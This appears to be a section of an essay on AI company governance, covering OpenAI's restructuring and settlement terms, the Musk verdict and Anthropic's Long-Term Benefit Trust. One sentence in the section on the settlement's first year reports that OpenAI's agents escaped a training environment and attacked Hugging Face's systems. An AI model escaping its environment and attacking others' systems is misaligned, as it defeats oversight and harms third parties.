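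The OpenAI and Nvidia boards each had the legal power to remove a chief executive they considered less than candid, and each reinstated him within two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, makes this comparison and argues that technology executives make themselves impossible to fire by threatening to destroy their companies. He had predicted that Huang would not return, and he says he underestimated how badly Nvidia would do without Huang.

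Nvidia's directors, though, faced pressure from a falling share price and the president of the United States rather than from a staff revolt. Mowshowitz reports that the shares fell 14% on the Friday before the reversal and rose 31% when it came. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. The case also involved national security questions that had no equivalent at OpenAI, and Nvidia's directors kept their seats.

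Nvidia's experience slightly weakens the theory that OpenAI's board failed because it was silent and hasty. Nvidia's directors gave employees a brief reason and held out for twelve days. Their interim chief executive, Colette Kress, raised the company's forecasts, and Henriques took the strong results as proof that Nvidia did not need Huang. The board rehired Huang six days later. But Nvidia's directors were not well prepared either. Linda Ford, who heads a professional body for governance specialists, told Fortune that they had no succession plan and that the episode showed "how hard it is for a board to hold its position" when one person dominates a company.

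Other dismissals have lasted. Tian lists Mark Hurd at the computer maker HP, Harry Stonecipher at Boeing and Steve Easterbrook at McDonald's, who all lost their jobs over relationships or for concealing them. All three worked for ordinary companies, so the reversal at Nvidia was not typical of such companies' boards. How badly a company needs its chief executive seems to matter more than whether a charity controls it.

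Nonprofit status left OpenAI's directors more isolated than directors of a listed company, who can ask large shareholders for support when they dismiss a chief executive. The OpenAI nonprofit had no shareholders, and the investors in its for-profit subsidiary wanted Altman back.

Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the critique of mission guardians, told Kahn that Nvidia's directors seemed to have served their shareholders well, since the market had welcomed Huang's return. OpenAI's directors could not defend giving in on those grounds, because their duty was to the charity's mission and not to the value of anyone's shares.

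## How the episode was used in arguments over OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's governance

Thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The argument over that plan lasted until October 2025. Most of the main documents on both sides never mention Altman's firing, and the few people who brought it up used it to support opposite conclusions.

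### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 reversal

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) published a plan to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

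OpenAI said it was restructuring because it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The announcement does not mention November 2023, but Audacy's October 2025 report *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring to Altman's removal and return. That is plausible, because investors had just learned that they could lose everything over a weekend without a vote. However, the evidence for financial pressure is more direct, since OpenAI's lawyers later acknowledged that its recent investments depended on a change of structure.

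The crisis became part of the argument over OpenAI's restructuring on 9 April 2025, when a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In the petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, they argued that threats from Microsoft and the staff, who both had large financial interests in OpenAI, had forced out the critical directors and badly damaged the nonprofit's ability to oversee the company. They pointed out that in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team on long-term AI risks, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. The old board might not have saved that team either, but its inability to stand up to investors supported the petitioners' request that Bonta move the charity's assets to organisations independent of OpenAI.

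The better-known open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), did not mention the firing. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose idea of amoral drift critics have applied to the crisis. The letter called for the nonprofit to keep control and argued that no sale price could make up for losing it. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. Describing how quickly the board collapsed would have been awkward for the signatories, though that may not be why they left the firing out.

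They conceded that the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove those safeguards. In a footnote, they answered the objection that OpenAI's record shows the structure does not work. They wrote that the structure creates a commitment officials can enforce, so the remedy for a breach is to enforce it. This is a good answer where OpenAI breaks a legal duty, but it does not help much with November 2023, when employees and investors defeated the board without anyone needing to break a legal duty.

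On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, credited civic leaders and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Neither he nor Altman, who wrote to employees the same day, mentioned the crisis. State officials with the power to sue had got OpenAI's leaders to give up part of their plan, something the directors of 2023 never managed to do. But the leaders kept the part that investors had asked for, which was to have the PBC issue ordinary stock and to remove the caps on profits.

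In a reply that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that the meaning of "control" had changed. The nonprofit's board had managed the business directly, but as a controlling shareholder the nonprofit might only be able to choose the PBC's directors. Those directors would have to balance the mission against profit, and so would any replacements if the nonprofit fired them. This letter does not mention the crisis either.

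Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition with their own account of November 2023. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), they told Bonta that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever", citing five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a new committee on mission and strategy. They attributed Altman's return to "a wave of support" that included nearly all employees, and said there was "zero support" for the claim that those employees had acted only for money.

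The lawyers were right to reject "only", but "zero support" is too strong, because many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal the firing had put at risk. They also describe the employees' letter as support without mentioning the employees' threat to leave. The reforms are improvements, and the hotline might have brought complaints to the directors sooner, but the reforms do not show that the new board could make a dismissal last.

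### The terms of the October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. Their conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Neither document mentions the 2023 crisis.

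The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that gives its board the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC also needs the foundation's consent to change its mission or sell itself.

The critics who had written in April and May noted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that other shareholders can remove directors too. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation owns 26% of the shares. If it opposed a removal, and each share carried one vote, its opponents would need about nine in ten of the other shares (66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points). That is strong protection, but it would weaken as OpenAI issued new stock. If the foundation's stake fell to 15%, its opponents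 would need fewer than eight in ten.

The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly held about 2%, plus the right to all profits above the caps. It received a warrant in place of that right, entitling it to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The critics worry that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution.

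The PBC's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot join the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information it receives. OpenAI also had to name, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. The other directors may sit on both boards, with annual training on the duties they owe to each.

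Not For Private Gain judged the result a "significant downgrade" from the old structure but much better than the December 2024 plan. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The firing is an obvious counterexample, though Weissman could reply that a decision reversed within five days did not impose the nonprofit's values.

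### Whether these terms would have helped the board in 2023

In 2023 the nonprofit's board managed the company and could dismiss Altman itself. Today the nonprofit chooses the PBC's directors, and the decision to dismiss him would normally fall to them, which adds a step. Because the two boards are nearly identical, the same people could still act quickly, but as PBC directors they would have to weigh shareholders' interests unless the matter concerned safety or security. The 2023 directors gave Altman's lack of candour as their reason for dismissing him. A board in the same position now would have to show that a chief executive who misleads directors is a safety problem, or else justify the cost to investors.

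The foundation's stake makes it richer than the charity was in 2023, but the stake consists of OpenAI shares, which would lose value like everyone else's if the staff walked out. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for work on health and on making society more resilient to AI, so a director could honestly believe that a fight with employees would hurt the charity. This makes the foundation more like the owners of Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose charitable work depends on profits.

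The committee's power to halt releases gives later directors a less drastic option than firing the chief executive, though it would not have helped the directors in 2023, who were not trying to stop a model. A short delay keeps the chief executive in place and preserves most of investors' money, so it seems less likely to start a revolt.

The committee still has to know when to step in. Kolter is entitled to the information the PBC's directors receive, but the complaint in 2023 was that Altman kept things from the directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) adds that under OpenAI's internal rules the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though the committee can overrule that decision.

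The attorneys general might have made more difference. Members of the foundation's mission committee must now be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the PBC's senior managers every quarter. In 2023, the directors had no powerful outsider on their side. An official who already knew about their concerns could have given their decision some credibility when they would not explain it. That would have helped with public opinion and perhaps swayed some employees, but no attorney general can order researchers to stay. OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, but not before firing or rehiring a chief executive.

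None of the terms weakens employees' threat to leave for Microsoft, which defeated the old board, and the restructuring may have strengthened it. Employees can now hold ordinary stock with no cap on its value. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that rivals were offering researchers lucrative packages. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI, so a team that moved there might have to leave less of its work behind.

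### The Musk verdict and the settlement's first year

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers cited Altman's return as proof that the nonprofit was a shell, while OpenAI's side relied on the board's formal decisions. Altman's firing is hard to reconcile with the claim that the nonprofit was a shell, but the board does not seem to have been firmly in control either, since it had to leave so that he could come back.

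Musk lost in May 2026 because he had brought his claims too late, so the verdict did not settle which of these accounts is right. His side's argument that the nonprofit had been "an illusion" since 2018 may have hurt his case, because it suggested that he could have sued earlier. Even a verdict on the merits could have left open whether the board had the practical power to dismiss the chief executive. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, and a company can keep to its purpose even if its board lacks that power.

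According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI cited evidence from the lawsuit when it asked Bonta to revisit the settlement. In October 2026 critics published an *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

The critics' main complaint was that the foundation and the PBC shared directors. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board. Stokel-Walker reports that he also observes the PBC's board without a vote. With his appointment, two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also directors of the PBC. The critics called the appointment a late public relations move. It came weeks before the deadline and soon after news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging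 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI has described the structure much more favourably. When the restructuring closed, Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes after its discussions and that both the company and the public were better for them.

The critics' point about timing is weak, because OpenAI met the deadline and its motives do not limit what Christiano can do once he joins. Their point about numbers is stronger, because Kolter and Christiano could win a vote of the full foundation board only with the support of four directors who also owe duties to the PBC. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

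The report card is wrong on one detail, its claim that California's memorandum requires the foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly. The memorandum contains no such clause, but it does require the PBC to supply staff and services that the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what those are, the foundation's board decides, so a board that wanted a well-staffed committee could insist on one.

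### What the two readings imply for Anthropic

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, three years after Altman's firing. Like OpenAI's for-profit arm, it is a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three.

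Anthropic's guardians also face a legal limit that OpenAI's did not in 2023. A large enough majority of stockholders can remove them, as Fried and Reiter note. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, presumably by this route. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists co-founders Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. If the trust's directors dismissed either one, that person would belong to the group best placed to reverse the decision.

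Someone who thinks the 2023 board proved its worth by acting without investors' consent would see this provision as a step backwards. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss a chief executive, but stockholders might have the last word. Fried and Reiter's argument supports this kind of provision, since they worry about guardians whom nobody can remove.

To someone who thinks employees and investors held the real power in 2023, the provision matters less, because Anthropic's founders and staff could threaten to leave whatever the documents said. A vote would at least give them a less destructive way to resist. It would also measure the opposition without anyone having to resign, whereas OpenAI's directors had to guess how many people would really leave. The drawback is that the trust depends on the consent of insiders it may one day need to overrule. The founders'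 votes help protect the trust from outside shareholders, but the revolt at OpenAI came largely from insiders.

The listing also changes the financial pressure. Once employees can sell their shares on the open market, their savings no longer depend on a single tender offer, as many employees' savings did at OpenAI. But a public share price can fall as soon as a company announces a dismissal, which would put a different pressure on the directors.

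Much also depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic's board have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's documents are clearer on this point, because they give its safety committee the authority to halt a release.

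### A safety committee required by law

OpenAI and Anthropic designed these arrangements themselves or negotiated them with officials, and no other AI company has to copy them. Fan and Nguyen think such custom structures are full of conflicts of interest. They propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Toner and McCauley wanted outside regulation, whereas this proposal would leave the decisions to directors. Because the committee would be mandatory, investors could not make funding conditional on abolishing it, and a startup could not gain an advantage over its rivals by never creating one.

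A legal requirement would not give the committee more practical power than OpenAI's has now. The focus on startups also leaves a gap. If such a law had been in force in 2023, OpenAI's employees could still have carried out their threat to move to Microsoft, which is not a startup and would not have been covered. Extending the rule to every developer of powerful models would close that gap, though employees could still refuse to work for a particular board.
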